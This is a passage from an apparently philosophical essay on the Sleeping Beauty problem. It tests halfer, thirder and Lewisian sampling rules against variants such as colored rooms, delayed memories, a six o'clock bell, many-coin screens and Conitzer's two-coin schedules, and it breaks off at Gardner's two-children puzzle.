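| White's device | c | 1/3 | 1/(3 − c) | 1/(3 − c) |
| A random mark, one of n | 1/n | 1/3 | 1/(3 − 1/n) | 1/2 |
| Technicolor Beauty | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

### Accepting that the mark matters

In Meacham's example, Beauty wakes in a black room on Monday and a white one on Tuesday if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, a second coin determines the color of her Monday room. Meacham accepts the Halfer Rule's answer that her credence in heads should be 1/2 until she opens her eyes and 1/3 afterward, whichever color she sees. He agrees that she can foresee this change and admits that this violates Reflection.

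He thinks his rule at least changes her credence at the right moment. A thirder's credence in heads falls to 1/3 while her eyes are still closed, when she knows no more about what the world is like than she did on Sunday. Under his rule, it falls when she learns a fact about the world, for instance that it isn't one where the coin landed heads and her only room was white.

Dorr had already attacked this position. He imagines that Beauty wakes in a state of sensory deprivation, knowing that in a moment she may open her eyes and see the weather. It seems absurd to him that she should keep a credence of 1/2 until she looks, when she knows that whatever she sees will justify lowering it.

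White's device shows why Meacham's defense falls short. With the device, a fact about the world also lowered Beauty's credence in heads, but runs in which she slept throughout offset the drop. With the colored rooms nothing offsets it, because she is certain to wake and every color she might see counts against heads. She could produce the same effect herself by tossing a coin from her pocket each time she wakes. One toss per waking would lower her credence to 2/5 and ten would bring it almost to 1/3, however they landed. Titelbaum similarly complains that this rule makes a fly buzzing into the room, or a researcher's cough in the middle of a question, relevant to how the experiment's coin landed.

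Meacham himself raises another problem for his view, which he calls the varied brains argument. Suppose you might have any of n different experiences in the next second. In a "normal" world, you have just one of them. In a "strange" world, scientists are also creating n brains in vats, one for each experience. Whatever you experience will rule out most of the normal worlds and none of the strange ones. If n is a million and you began with a credence of 1/1,000 in the strange worlds, the Halfer Rule makes you about 99.9 percent confident a second later that you are in a strange world.

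He replies that this happens only to someone with peculiar starting beliefs, who takes seriously only those strange worlds that are sure to match her experience. Most of us also take seriously strange worlds that wouldn't match, and experience eliminates these along with the normal ones. He therefore considers the result less serious than the skeptical conclusions he draws from Elga's view, which he thinks affect ordinary people.

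That defense works for brains in vats, but Dorr mentions a case that is harder to dismiss as outlandish, and credits it to Bostrom. Two theories might both imply that the universe is so large that every possible human experience occurs somewhere in it. If all that counts is whether an experience like yours occurs, no observation can favor either theory, because both guarantee that it does. A physicist who followed the Halfer Rule could never test such theories against each other, even if one implied that nearly everyone sees a given reading on an instrument and the other implied that almost nobody does.

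So accepting the mark as evidence is consistent, and it keeps the principle that only worldly facts bear on worldly propositions. But in any realistic laboratory, the halfer will then agree with the thirder to several decimal places within seconds of waking, and she has to explain why she disagreed until then.

### Marks singled out beforehand

*Beauty and the Bets*, a LessWrong post from March 2024, argues that the color of the paper is evidence only if Beauty singled out that color in advance. On this view, if she chose red on Sunday and then sees red, her credence in heads should fall to 1/3. If she chose nothing, or sees the other color, she learns only that the paper is red or blue, which she already knew, so her credence should stay at 1/2. The same goes for rare events, such as a particular sequence of coin tosses. Beauty should update if she guessed the sequence before tossing it,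 but not otherwise, since she was bound to toss some sequence.

The post supports this with a bet. On each waking, Beauty may bet on tails. She loses 3 dollars if the coin landed heads and wins 2 dollars if it landed tails, and the bet counts only once per experiment however often she accepts it. If she always accepts, she loses 50 cents per experiment on average. If she accepts only when she sees red, she bets in half the heads runs and all the tails runs, and gains 25 cents per experiment on average. The post claims that thirders miss this strategy because they think the color is not evidence about how the coin landed.

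Thirders can make this profit too. A thirder who plans to accept only on red has credence 1/3 in heads when she sees it, and expects to gain 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3, or 33 cents. If she planned to accept on both colors, she would expect to lose 33 cents, because the bet counts only once and each acceptance after tails would be worth half the winnings. Both calculations lead her to the right policy. The colored paper ensures that she accepts exactly once after tails, which it can do without being evidence about the coin. In the comments, a critic objects that thirders can follow the same strategy once they know how the bet pays. A reader who worked out the profit for a companion post, *Should you refuse this bet in Technicolor Sleeping Beauty*, also concluded that it has no bearing on the dispute between halfers and thirders.

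The idea of singling out a color is partly right. In 400 runs of Technicolor Beauty, about 300 contain a red waking, and 100 of those are heads runs. The same is true of blue. The two groups overlap in the 200 tails runs, so heads runs can make up a third of each group and half of the total. What Beauty's sister may infer from a color depends on how she learns it. If she asks on Wednesday whether Beauty ever saw red, and the answer is yes, she should lower her credence in heads to 1/3. If she instead asks a researcher to pick one of Beauty's wakings at random and name its color, she should stay at 1/2.

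But Beauty would have seen the paper her friend put there whether she had privately chosen red, blue or nothing. Two subjects in identical experiments might choose red and blue respectively with their eyes closed, then both open them and see red. On the post's view, only the one who chose red should lower her credence in heads, although each knows everything relevant that the other knows. We can usually use evidence we didn't predict, as a detective can use a size eleven footprint without having guessed the size beforehand. Unforeseen details mislead us when someone has picked them out from many others because they were striking, and nobody has done that here.

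Choosing in advance also doesn't remove the foreseeable drop. If Beauty has chosen red, her credence in Heads will fall to 1/3 if she sees red and stay at 1/2 if she sees blue. Since it can't rise, she still expects it to be lower on average after she looks. The reply makes the problem that Dorr raised for the Halfer Rule less serious but doesn't solve it.

A commenter on the post suggests a simpler position, that marks are never evidence about the coin. Suppose an experimenter makes one series of 1,000 tosses if a coin lands heads, and two if it lands tails. You ask him to describe one series chosen at random, and he reports 1,000 heads in a row. Such a series was more likely to occur at least once if he made two, but his report isn't evidence that the coin landed tails, because with two series he might have described the other. If Beauty's waking is like that report, her credence in heads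 should stay at 1/2 whatever marks she sees.

Schwarz reaches a similar view by another route. He thinks that on Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 even conditional on what she will notice when she wakes, such as the hum of an air conditioner or dim lighting. The same is plausible for colored paper, since the next paper she sees is as likely to be red after heads as after tails. But a thirder also treats the color as irrelevant, and keeps her credence at 1/3 before and after seeing it. So the irrelevance of marks counts against the Halfer Rule, but it can't settle whether the credence should be 1/2 or 1/3.

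A halfer who ignores the color also faces a disagreement like the one with the technician under Toggled, but here neither person knows the date. Suppose an assistant works only on the red-paper day and, like Beauty, doesn't know whether that is Monday or Tuesday. If he finds her awake, he should say 1/3, for the technician's reason. Beauty sees the same red paper and knows the same rules, yet she says 1/2.

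## Waking her on the other day and telling her the result

In almost all the schedules so far, Beauty sleeps through one of the two days if the coin lands heads. The researchers could wake her on that day too and tell her the result, so that she is awake on both days however the coin lands. It seems that this extra waking shouldn't affect what she believes on the other wakings, when she doesn't know the result. Thirders have based several arguments on this idea, and the two halfing rules respond to them in opposite ways.

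### Dorr's minute and Arntzenius's pinch

Dorr (2002) gave an argument of this kind in defense of Elga. Bradley (2003) quotes the defense at length and then disputes it in *Sleeping Beauty: a note on Dorr's argument for 1/3*. In Dorr's version, the researchers wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, however the coin lands. On Monday night they give her the usual drug if the coin landed tails, or a weaker one that only delays her memories if it landed heads. If she wakes on Tuesday after heads, the first minute feels like any other waking. Then her memories of Monday return, and she realizes that it is Tuesday and that the coin landed heads.

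Arntzenius arrived at much the same argument independently in 2003. In his version, as White describes it, Beauty has a vivid dream on Tuesday after heads instead of waking up. The dream differs from waking life only in that it doesn't hurt when she pinches herself.

During the first minute, or before the pinch, Beauty has four possibilities: heads-Monday, heads-Tuesday, tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday. Dorr and Bradley both give each a credence of 1/4. All three rules also give 1/4, because each world has a prior probability of 1/2 and contains two experiences that feel alike. The minute then passes and no memories return.

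- Thirder Rule: three wakings remain, each with weight 1/2, so heads gets 1/3.
- Sampling Rule: no memories return on half the heads wakings and on all the tails wakings. The weights are 1/4 and 1/2, so heads gets 1/3.
- Halfer Rule: both worlds contain a waking on which no memories return, so she eliminates neither, and heads stays at 1/2.

Under the Halfer Rule, all her credence in heads-Tuesday moves to heads-Monday, which rises from 1/4 to 1/2, while the two tails wakings stay at 1/4 each. Conditionalization would raise all three proportionally, from 1/4 to 1/3. A Lewisian halfer accepts conditionalization for evidence like this, and so must give heads a credence of 1/3.

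Dorr then argues that nothing relevant distinguishes this case from the original. White compares his reasoning to a sorites, an argument made of steps that each seem too small to matter. If it makes no difference whether the memories take a minute or half a minute to return, it should make no difference whether they take a second or no time at all. With no delay, Beauty wakes on Tuesday after heads with her memory intact, which is how Dorr told the original story. He later admitted, in a footnote to *A challenge for halfers*, that he had "sneakily changed the story" in this respect. Waking her on both days keeps the amount of conscious life the same however the coin lands, which his view requires for an answer of exactly 1/3.

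Dorr's series of cases therefore stops just before Classic, where Beauty sleeps through Tuesday after heads. Under the Sampling Rule, her credence in heads is 1/3 for every delay, including none, because she wakes twice after heads and only one of those wakings leaves her unsure of the result. It rises to 1/2 only when the researchers let her sleep through Tuesday. So a Lewisian can accept Dorr's whole series and still be a halfer about Classic.

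### A bell at six o'clock

Karlander and Spectre describe a case, suggested to them by John Hawthorne, in which Beauty is awake on both days and no memories return. The researchers erase her memory on Monday night, and she doesn't know which day it is. A bell rings at six in the evening on Monday however the coin landed, but on Tuesday only if it landed tails.

Until six o'clock, she has credence 1/4 in each of the four possibilities. The probability that the bell will ring today is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and the probability that it will ring today and the coin landed heads is 1/4. When she hears it, her credence in heads should therefore fall to 1/3. If the bell doesn't ring at six o'clock, she can be certain that the coin landed heads and that it is Tuesday.

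The bell case answers the objection that Karlander and Spectre's calculation for Classic uses a prior credence about the day that Beauty never has. Here she has it for hours. Karlander and Spectre think only an accident of human biology prevents us from doing the same in Classic, since a creature that could reason in its sleep might learn from a bell exactly what Beauty learns from waking. They consider it unreasonable to accept 1/3 after the bell but not after an ordinary waking.

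Under the Halfer Rule, hearing the bell leaves her credence in heads at 1/2, because it rings at least once in either world, but silence would raise it to 1. During the afternoon she thinks there is a 1/4 chance of silence, so her expected credence after six o'clock is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 5/8. Her credence therefore rises on average, whereas learning the date in Classic lowered it on average. It is strange that she is only 50 percent confident of heads all afternoon when she knows that her confidence can go up at six but can't go down. Under the other two rules the average is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, as it should be.

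A halfer would do better to accept 1/3 in the bell case and in Dorr's case, and look for a difference between these cases and Classic.

### What she could have found out

Bradley agrees with Dorr about the changed story, including the final 1/3, but denies that it resembles the original. In Dorr's story, Beauty could have learned that it was Tuesday and that the coin had landed heads. A flood of memories would have made her certain of heads, so its absence must make heads less likely. In the original, she can't find out on waking that the coin landed heads, so not finding out tells her nothing about the coin. Similarly, a silent smoke alarm is evidence that there is no fire only if a fire would have set it off.

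His later article *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief* (2012) defends halfing in a similar way. It attributes the difficulty to selection effects, the ways a process determines what evidence someone gets, rather than to self-location itself.

The objection applies only to the version in which Beauty sleeps through Tuesday after heads. In Dorr's own telling of the original story, she wakes that day and remembers Monday, so she could have found out.

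Even for that version, one can't rely on a general rule that evidence counts only if one could have learned the opposite. White's waking device is already a counterexample, and Ackermans (2026) gives another in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*. You know that it is June but not the date. Someone tosses a coin and, if it lands heads and the date is not June 1, will kill you instantly after five seconds. Five seconds pass and you are still alive. Of the sixty equally likely combinations of date and result, 31 remain, and only one of them includes heads. You should be almost sure of tails, even though you couldn't have lived to learn the opposite.

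A halfer can answer that the world would have gone differently if you had died, or if White's device had never woken Beauty. But in Classic, "heads and Tuesday" is only a different time in a world that she still considers possible. This objection is better than Bradley's original one, but it returns the dispute to whether self-locating evidence bears on how the coin landed. Bradley also already accepts that ruling out heads-Tuesday is evidence for tails in Dorr's story, where it is likewise just another time in the heads world.

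Another reply, as White summarizes it, is that Beauty ends up with the same total information as in Classic. Once she rules out heads-Tuesday, her total information is that she is in one of the three remaining situations. Ackermans defends a variant in which Beauty dreams by appealing to a form of evidentialism, the general principle that people with the same relevant evidence may rationally have the same credences.

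The halfer will say, correctly, that Beauty's evidence differs between the schedules because she knows which one she is on. Knowing how one came by a piece of evidence often matters. But these schedules differ only in what happens on Tuesday after heads, and she knows it isn't Tuesday after heads. To explain why the difference still matters, a Lewisian has to treat her present waking as a draw from a pool that the extra waking would have enlarged. Bradley's objection therefore depends on the same unexplained draw as the Lewisian's answer to Toggled.

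Karlander and Spectre illustrate the oddity with an outsider's view of the experiment. Suppose you know that researchers are performing it on someone, but not whether they first put her to sleep on Saturday or Sunday night. On Monday morning you learn that she is awake. If the two starting dates were equally likely, you began with four equally likely combinations of date and coin result. Her being awake rules out the combination of Saturday and heads, so your credence in heads should be 1/3. All three rules agree on this because you have never lost track of the time.

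You could have learned that she was asleep, and she couldn't. If that difference justifies a different credence for her, she should say 1/2 even though you both know that she is awake today and that it is the first or second day of the experiment. The technician under Toggled disagreed with her in the same way, but he knew the date, and you don't know which day of the experiment it is.

Conitzer concludes from a different example that halfers who reject the Halfer Rule must let Beauty's credence depend on whether the researchers wake her in circumstances she could tell apart from her present ones. He notes that this dependence may seem unappealing and that thirders don't need it.

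Under the Sampling Rule, Beauty's credence in heads varies with how likely she is to be woken on the other day and told the result. Suppose that after heads in Classic, a nurse will wake Beauty on Tuesday and tell her the result with probability w, and will otherwise let her sleep. When Beauty wakes in doubt, the rule gives heads a credence of (2 − w)/(4 − w). This is 1/2 if the nurse never comes, 3/7 if she comes half the time, and 1/3 if she always comes. Yet whenever Beauty is in doubt, the nurse's visit is either still in the future or will never happen.

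### Informed, and the limits of the experiment

Button and colleagues try to show that the extra waking can't matter. They start from Toggled, in which Beauty is woken on only one day if the main coin lands heads, and a second coin determines which day. In the schedule they call Informed, the researchers also wake her on the other day and immediately tell her that the main coin landed heads.

| Main coin | Day coin | Prior probability | Monday | Tuesday |
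|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 1/4 | awake, hears nothing | awake, hears "heads" |
| Heads | Tails | 1/4 | awake, hears "heads" | awake, hears nothing |
| Tails | Either | 1/2 | awake, hears nothing | awake, hears nothing |

Suppose that she wakes and nobody tells her anything.

- Thirder Rule: the wakings on which she hears nothing have the same weights as the four wakings in Toggled, so heads gets 1/3.
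- Halfer Rule: every world contains a waking on which she hears nothing, so heads stays at 1/2.
- Sampling Rule: she hears nothing on half the wakings in either heads world, and on all the wakings in the tails world. The weights are 1/4 in total for heads and 1/2 for tails, so heads gets 1/3.

The Thirder Rule and the Halfer Rule each give the same answer here as in Toggled, but the Sampling Rule's answer changes from 1/2 to 1/3.

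Button and colleagues anticipate a defense of this difference that resembles Bradley's objection. Under Toggled, whenever Beauty wakes during the experiment, she can be sure that today is not the unused heads day. Under Informed, she learns this only if nobody tells her anything, and she might have learned the opposite. So she should revise her credence under Informed but not under Toggled.

They reply that the defense depends on where we say the experiment begins and ends. Their argument has four steps.

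1. The description of Toggled leaves out what Beauty knows on Sunday and Wednesday. Suppose she knows the result of the main coin on Sunday, forgets it overnight, and learns it again on Wednesday. This shouldn't affect her reasoning on Monday or Tuesday. Make the same addition to Informed.
2. If both coins land heads under Informed, she hears "heads" on Tuesday. She then knows just what she will know on Wednesday, so we could equally say that the experiment ended a day early.
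3. If the main coin lands heads and the day coin tails, she hears "heads" on Monday, which only repeats what she knew on Sunday. We could equally say that the experiment starts a day late.
4. Under this description, she hears nothing about the coin on any waking "during the experiment", as in Toggled. The supposed difference has disappeared, although nothing about her days has changed except what we call them.

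The argument works against anyone who relies on what Beauty was bound to learn during the experiment. A Lewisian might still say that the schedules really differ, however we describe them, because Beauty sleeps through the unused day in one and is awake in the other, even if we call that day "after the experiment". But Beauty is also awake on Wednesday in both schedules, and the Lewisian doesn't count that waking. The Lewisian has to explain why a Tuesday waking on which Beauty knows how the coin landed should count when a Wednesday waking with the same knowledge doesn't.

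Her answer depends heavily on this choice. Suppose she includes the same number m of wakings from outside the experiment in every world. Under Toggled, her present evidence fits one of m + 1 wakings if the coin landed heads and two of m + 2 if it landed tails, so the Sampling Rule gives heads a credence of (m + 2)/(3m + 4). Under Informed, every world contains m + 2 wakings, so the rule gives heads 1/3 whatever m is.

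| Outside wakings in the pool | Heads under Toggled | Heads under Informed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Wednesday only | 3/7 | 1/3 |
| Sunday and Wednesday | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| 10,000, roughly those of a young adult's life | 0.33336 | 1/3 |

The same formula applies to Classic. A Lewisian who counts all the mornings of her life is practically a thirder. To avoid this by counting only the mornings in the experiment, she has to explain why the others should be excluded.

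She could instead shrink the pool to the wakings that she can't tell apart from the present one. They would all fit her evidence, and the Sampling Rule would become the Halfer Rule. She would answer 1/2 under both Toggled and Informed, but she would also stay at 1/2 on learning in Classic that it is Monday, so she would no longer be a Lewisian.

A more promising option between these two is for her to count the wakings that begin in the same state of doubt as the present one, even if she later learns something that sets them apart. This preserves Lewis's 2/3 in Classic. It also makes Informed equivalent to Toggled, because if the researchers announce "heads" at once, she is never in doubt on that waking. But if they wait a second before speaking, the waking does begin in doubt, so she counts it, and her credence in heads after a second of silence is 1/3. Dorr's series of shrinking delays is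 a serious problem for this version of her view, because her answer jumps from 1/3 to 1/2 when the delay goes from very short to zero.

### Forty thousand coins

Button and colleagues argue that Informed is no different from Toggled, then add enough coins to settle the answer statistically. In the schedule they call Displayed, the researchers flip each of 40,000 numbered fair coins twice. They wake Beauty on both days, erasing her memory in between, and the first thing she sees each time is a screen.

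Each coin follows the pattern of Informed. If its first flip lands tails, its number appears on neither day. When the first flip lands heads, its number appears only on Tuesday if the second flip also lands heads, and only on Monday if the second lands tails. So when Beauty sees a number, she learns that the coin's first flip landed heads. On Sunday the researchers choose a number k at random, and they tell it to Beauty whenever she wakes. If she looks for k on the screen and doesn't find it, how confident should she be that the first flip of coin k landed heads?

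Each coin's number has a 1/4 chance of appearing on the screen on any given day, so Beauty should expect to see about 10,000 numbers. About 30,000 will be missing, roughly 20,000 because their coins landed tails and 10,000 because their coins landed heads but their numbers appear on the other day. About a third of the missing coins therefore landed heads. With this many coins, she can be more than 99.9 percent confident that the true share is within one percentage point of a third. Coin k is one of the missing coins, and she has no reason to think it unusual, so her credence that it landed heads should be about 1/3.

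She doesn't need to know what day it is. Because of the second flip, the share of missing coins that landed heads will almost certainly be near a third on both days, and she could have worked this out on Sunday. If every heads coin's number appeared on Tuesday instead, the pattern would match Classic. All 40,000 numbers would be missing on Monday, and about half of those coins would be heads, while none of the coins missing on Tuesday would be. Beauty would then have to decide how likely each day was, which is one of the things halfers and thirders disagree about.

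Button and colleagues argue that the other 39,999 coins shouldn't affect what Beauty thinks about coin k, because the coins are independent. The answer should therefore also be 1/3 in Informed and, by the boundary argument, in Toggled.

This may sound like Elga's long-run argument, in which a third of the wakings follow heads if the researchers repeat Classic many times. Halfers can answer that argument with Arntzenius's point that Beauty faces each bet twice after tails, so the frequency shows which bets she should accept, not what she should believe.

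For example, suppose a ticket costs 1 dollar and pays 3 dollars on heads. The buyer gains 2 dollars if the coin lands heads and loses 1 dollar twice if it lands tails, so the price is fair even though the probability of heads is 1/2.

In Displayed, the researchers run the experiment once and Beauty looks at one screen at one moment, so each missing coin counts only once. The coins that landed tails will also be missing on the other day, but that doesn't affect the share on today's screen. No one asks her to bet, either.

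The Lewisian can accept all this. Every world contains exactly two wakings, so the Sampling Rule agrees with the Thirder Rule and gives 1/3 whichever other numbers appear. She has to reject the earlier step, from Informed to Toggled, and the boundary argument doesn't quite force her to accept it.

But a similar count is possible without waking anyone on the unused day. Suppose 40,000 sleepers take part in Toggled on the same Monday and Tuesday, each in her own room with her own two coins. On either day about 30,000 of them will be awake, and the main coin will have landed heads for about 10,000 of those. A sleeper who wakes knows that she is one of the 30,000 and has no reason to think herself unusual. A Lewisian still has to say that her credence in heads is 1/2. She could reply that other people's coins have nothing to do with hers, but people routinely estimate their own chances from what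 happened to others in the same position.

### What the other numbers on the screen can change

Someone who follows the Halfer Rule instead answers 1/2 in Informed and about 1/3 in Displayed, and concludes that the other coins were relevant after all. Button and colleagues expect her to accept this as a surprising discovery, much as Meacham accepts that the color of a room can matter. They then use a smaller display to argue that the rule has another absurd consequence.

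Suppose there are N coins and Beauty wakes to a blank screen. How confident should she be that the first flip of coin 1 landed heads?

1. Each coin has three relevant outcomes: tails, heads with its number on Monday's screen, and heads with its number on Tuesday's. Their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so we can give them weights of 2, 1 and 1. The weight of a world is the product of the weights of its coins.
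2. Some day's screen is blank only if all the heads coins have their numbers on the same day. Beauty eliminates every other world.
3. The worlds with no numbers on Monday have a total weight of 3^N, because each coin contributes 2 for tails and 1 for Tuesday. The worlds with no numbers on Tuesday also have a total of 3^N. This counts the world where every coin lands tails twice, so we subtract its weight once. The total is 2 × 3^N − 2^N.
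4. In the surviving worlds where coin 1 landed heads, its number appears on one of two days, and the other N − 1 coins must leave the opposite day blank. These worlds have a total weight of 2 × 3^(N−1).
5. Dividing the second total by the first gives 3^(N−1)/(3^N − 2^(N−1)).

| Number of coins | Halfer Rule, heads for coin 1, blank screen |
|---|---|
| 1 (Informed) | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/7 |
| 3 | 9/23 |
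| 4 | 27/73 |
| 10 | about 0.336 |

The value tends to 1/3 as N grows. If at least one other number appears and 1 does not, the Halfer Rule gives exactly 1/3 for any N. With two coins, for example, if only the number 2 appears, on either day, then coin 1 either landed tails (weight 2) or landed heads and has its number on the other day (weight 1).

So with two coins, Beauty's credence in heads for coin 1 is 3/7 if the screen is blank and 1/3 if it shows only a 2. Button and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that information about coin 2 is relevant to coin 1. But since the coins are independent, they would expect it to be equally relevant whether or not the 2 appears. They call the difference between 3/7 and 1/3 "genuinely absurd".

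A defender of the Halfer Rule can explain the difference by saying that the number 2 matters because it distinguishes today from the other day, not because of any connection between the coins. A number never appears on both days, so if Beauty sees a 2 she can think of today as "the day with the 2", as Titelbaum's Beauty could think of "the red-paper day". A blank screen distinguishes the days less well, because both screens may be blank. If coin 1 landed tails and one day's screen is blank, the other is blank too with probability (2/3)^(N−1). Substituting this for p in 1/(3 − p), the formula for marks that may or may not match, gives the values in the table. Anyone who has accepted the rule's answers about weather and colored paper should therefore expect these results, and they add little to the case against the rule.

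The more serious difficulty is that both values are below 1/2. Suppose the researchers cover the part of the screen where a 2 might appear. Beauty sees that there is no 1, and the Halfer Rule gives heads a credence of 1/2, as in Informed. She knows that when they remove the cover, her credence will fall to 3/7 or 1/3.

Covering most of the large screen also rules out the reply that the other coins give her new information. Suppose Beauty can see only the place where k would appear, and it is blank. Every coin's number is missing on at least one day, so the Halfer Rule eliminates no worlds, and her credence in heads for coin k is 1/2. Without seeing the other 39,999 places, she already knows that k is one of the coins missing from today's screen and that about a third of those coins landed heads. When the researchers uncover the screen, she learns which numbers are missing, but her estimate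 of the share of heads among them doesn't change. Under the rule, she must nevertheless lower her credence to 1/3.

She might reply that k isn't a random choice from today's missing coins, because the researchers chose it from all 40,000, and whichever coin they chose was going to be missing on one day or the other. This reply would be stronger if she had been certain to find k missing today. But she is awake on both days, and before she looked, there was a one in four chance that she would see it.

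## Two coins, one shown each day

Conitzer finds a similar fault in the Halfer Rule using only two coins. The researchers toss both on Sunday. They wake Beauty on Monday and Tuesday however the coins land, and erase her memory in between. On Monday they show her the first coin, and on Tuesday the second. She can see how that day's coin landed, but the coins look alike, so she can't tell which day it is.

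| | Heads, heads (1/4) | Heads, tails (1/4) | Tails, heads (1/4) | Tails, tails (1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | sees heads | sees heads | sees tails | sees tails |
| Tuesday | sees heads | sees tails | sees heads | sees tails |

The question is how confident she should be that the coins match (both heads or both tails). On Sunday the answer is 1/2. Suppose she wakes and sees heads.

- Halfer Rule: she strikes out only the world with two tails. The other three worlds are equally likely, and the coins match in one of them, so her credence in a match is 1/3.
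- Thirder Rule: there are four wakings on which she sees heads, each with weight 1/4. Two of them are in the world with two heads, so her credence in a match is 1/2.
- Sampling Rule: she sees heads on all her wakings in the world with two heads, and on half of them in each mixed world. The weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so her credence in a match is 1/2.

If she sees tails, the figures are the same.

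Conitzer thinks the answer is obviously 1/2, because the result of one fair coin is no evidence about whether another fair coin matches it. The usual dispute about extra wakings also seems irrelevant here, since Beauty wakes twice however the coins land. But she sees heads on both wakings if both coins land heads, and on only one if the coins differ. The Halfer Rule ignores that difference, as it did when she saw a random mark.

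The coins have to be fair. If each had a 2/3 chance of landing heads, the prior probability of a match would be 5/9. Seeing tails would then be evidence against a match, because the other coin probably landed heads. Her credence in a match should fall to 1/3 if she sees tails and rise to 2/3 if she sees heads, as both the Thirder and Sampling Rules say it should. The Halfer Rule gives 1/5 for tails and 1/2 for heads, which are both below 5/9, so under that rule seeing either face counts against a match.

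The error grows if we replace the coins with dice. Two dice match with probability 1/6. Whatever number Beauty sees, 11 of the 36 possible combinations include it, and both dice show it in only one of those. The Halfer Rule therefore lowers her credence in a match to 1/11 as soon as she sees any number.

### Down to 1/3 and back up

On Sunday, someone who follows the Halfer Rule can be certain that her credence in a match will be 1/3 on both Monday and Tuesday, once she has seen that day's coin. By Reflection, it should already be 1/3 on Sunday. Conitzer thinks this conflict with Reflection is worse than the thirder's supposed one in Classic, because Beauty is now awake on both days with the same credence, so considering the days together doesn't help her.

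Conitzer then makes the problem worse by having the researchers tell Beauty what day it is a little while after she has seen the coin. Suppose she saw heads and learns that it is Monday. She then knows that the first coin landed heads, so only two worlds remain, and the coins match in one of them. Under the Halfer Rule, her credence in a match rises to 1/2. Her credence also rises to 1/2 if she learns that it is Tuesday.

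| Credence in a match | On waking, before seeing the coin | After seeing the coin | After learning the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder Rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Halfer Rule | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Sampling Rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

So when she looks at the coin, her credence is 1/3, but she knows it will rise to 1/2 in a few minutes, whichever day the researchers announce. She stays awake and forgets nothing in the meantime. Conitzer calls this perhaps the most egregious violation of Reflection in the discussion.

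He compares it with Shangri La, an example of Arntzenius's in which a rational person also foresees a change of credence. A traveler has experience A if a coin lands heads and experience B if it lands tails. Later, someone will replace any memory of B with a false memory of A, but will leave a true memory of A alone. During A, the traveler is certain that the coin landed heads. He also knows that his credence in heads will later be 1/2, even though nobody will have touched his memory, because he won't be able to rule out that his memory of A is false. His change of credence is justified by a loss of information. The same justification isn't available to Beauty, because she loses no information when she hears the date.

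A defender of the Halfer Rule can say that each step is an ordinary update on a worldly fact. The probability that the coins match is 1/3 given that at least one landed heads, and 1/2 given that the first landed heads or given that the second did. These figures are correct, but they justify her credences only if seeing heads, before she hears the date, amounts to learning that at least one coin landed heads, and that depends on how she came to see heads.

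She could try to avoid the practical consequences by betting differently. Suppose that after she sees the coin, a bookmaker pays her 2 dollars for a ticket that pays 6 dollars if the coins match. Once she knows the day, he sells her an identical ticket for 3 dollars. The tickets cancel out, leaving her a dollar poorer. But she makes this trade on two heads wakings if both coins landed heads, and on only one if they differ. A halfer who allows for the repetition, as Arntzenius recommends, will ask 3 dollars for the first ticket and break even. She is then betting on a match at even odds, although she claims to be only one-third confident of it.

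### Leaving her asleep on tails days

If the Halfer Rule fails, a halfer needs another rule, and Conitzer uses a second schedule to test possible replacements. The researchers now wake Beauty only on days when that day's coin landed heads, and they explain the schedule to her on Sunday.

| | Heads, heads (1/4) | Heads, tails (1/4) | Tails, heads (1/4) | Tails, tails (1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | sees heads | sees heads | asleep | asleep |
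| Tuesday | sees heads | asleep | sees heads | asleep |

When she wakes, she knows that today's coin landed heads even before she sees it, so the coins match only if both did. The Thirder Rule still gives two heads a credence of 1/2, because the four heads wakings are the same as in the first schedule. The Halfer Rule still gives 1/3. Under the Sampling Rule, her credence in two heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3, because she now sees heads on every waking in each of the three remaining worlds, and each world has weight 1/4.

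Conitzer argues that any reasonable halfer has to say 1/3 here. Waking rules out two tails, and the two mixed worlds should get equal credence by symmetry. The only apparent reason to give the two-heads world more credence than either mixed world is the thirder's reason that she wakes twice in it.

He then asks how leaving her asleep on tails days could change what she should believe on a heads day. If it doesn't, the halfer's credence of 1/3 also applies under the first schedule, where he considers it untenable. If it does, her credence on a heads day depends on whether the researchers would have woken her on a tails day, even though she can see that today isn't one. The Halfer Rule leads to the first consequence and the Sampling Rule to the second. A thirder avoids both because her credence is 1/2 under either schedule.

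Suppose the researchers wake Beauty on each tails day with probability w, deciding separately each time. When she sees heads, the Sampling Rule then gives her a credence of 1/(3 − w) that both coins landed heads. This credence rises with w, from 1/3 if they never wake her on tails days to 2/5 if they do so half the time and 1/2 if they always do.

Suppose Beauty is looking at heads when a researcher comes in to correct her instructions. She had been told that she would also be woken on tails days, but on Sunday the researchers decided not to do this, to save money. If Beauty is a Lewisian, she must lower her credence in two heads from 1/2 to 1/3. A thirder sees no reason to, since the correction concerns only days on which the coin landed tails. If today is Monday, the decision may not have had any effect yet.

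Learning the date makes the Lewisian's answer even stranger. Suppose the researchers tell her under the cost-cutting schedule that it is Monday. She now knows that the first coin landed heads and that the second will determine whether she wakes tomorrow. Monday accounts for half of her wakings if both coins land heads, and all of them if only the first does. These two possibilities therefore get weights of 1/8 and 1/4, so her credence in two heads stays at 1/3.

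That satisfies Reflection, but it also makes her credence in the second coin landing heads 1/3. The researchers don't need that coin until Monday night, so they could toss it then. If they did, she would be twice as confident of tails as of heads for a fair coin that nobody has tossed. This is Lewis's credence of 2/3 in Classic with heads and tails swapped. Someone who follows the Halfer Rule moves from 1/3 to 1/2 on hearing the date, whichever day it is, and so violates Reflection again under this schedule.

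### Two children and how one learns about them

It is sometimes reasonable for evidence to depend on what would have happened otherwise, as in a puzzle about families that Martin Gardner popularized in *Scientific American* in 1959. Suppose a family has two children, each equally likely to be a boy or a girl, independently of the other. If at least one is a girl, how likely is it that both are girls? (Gardner's version asked about boys.)

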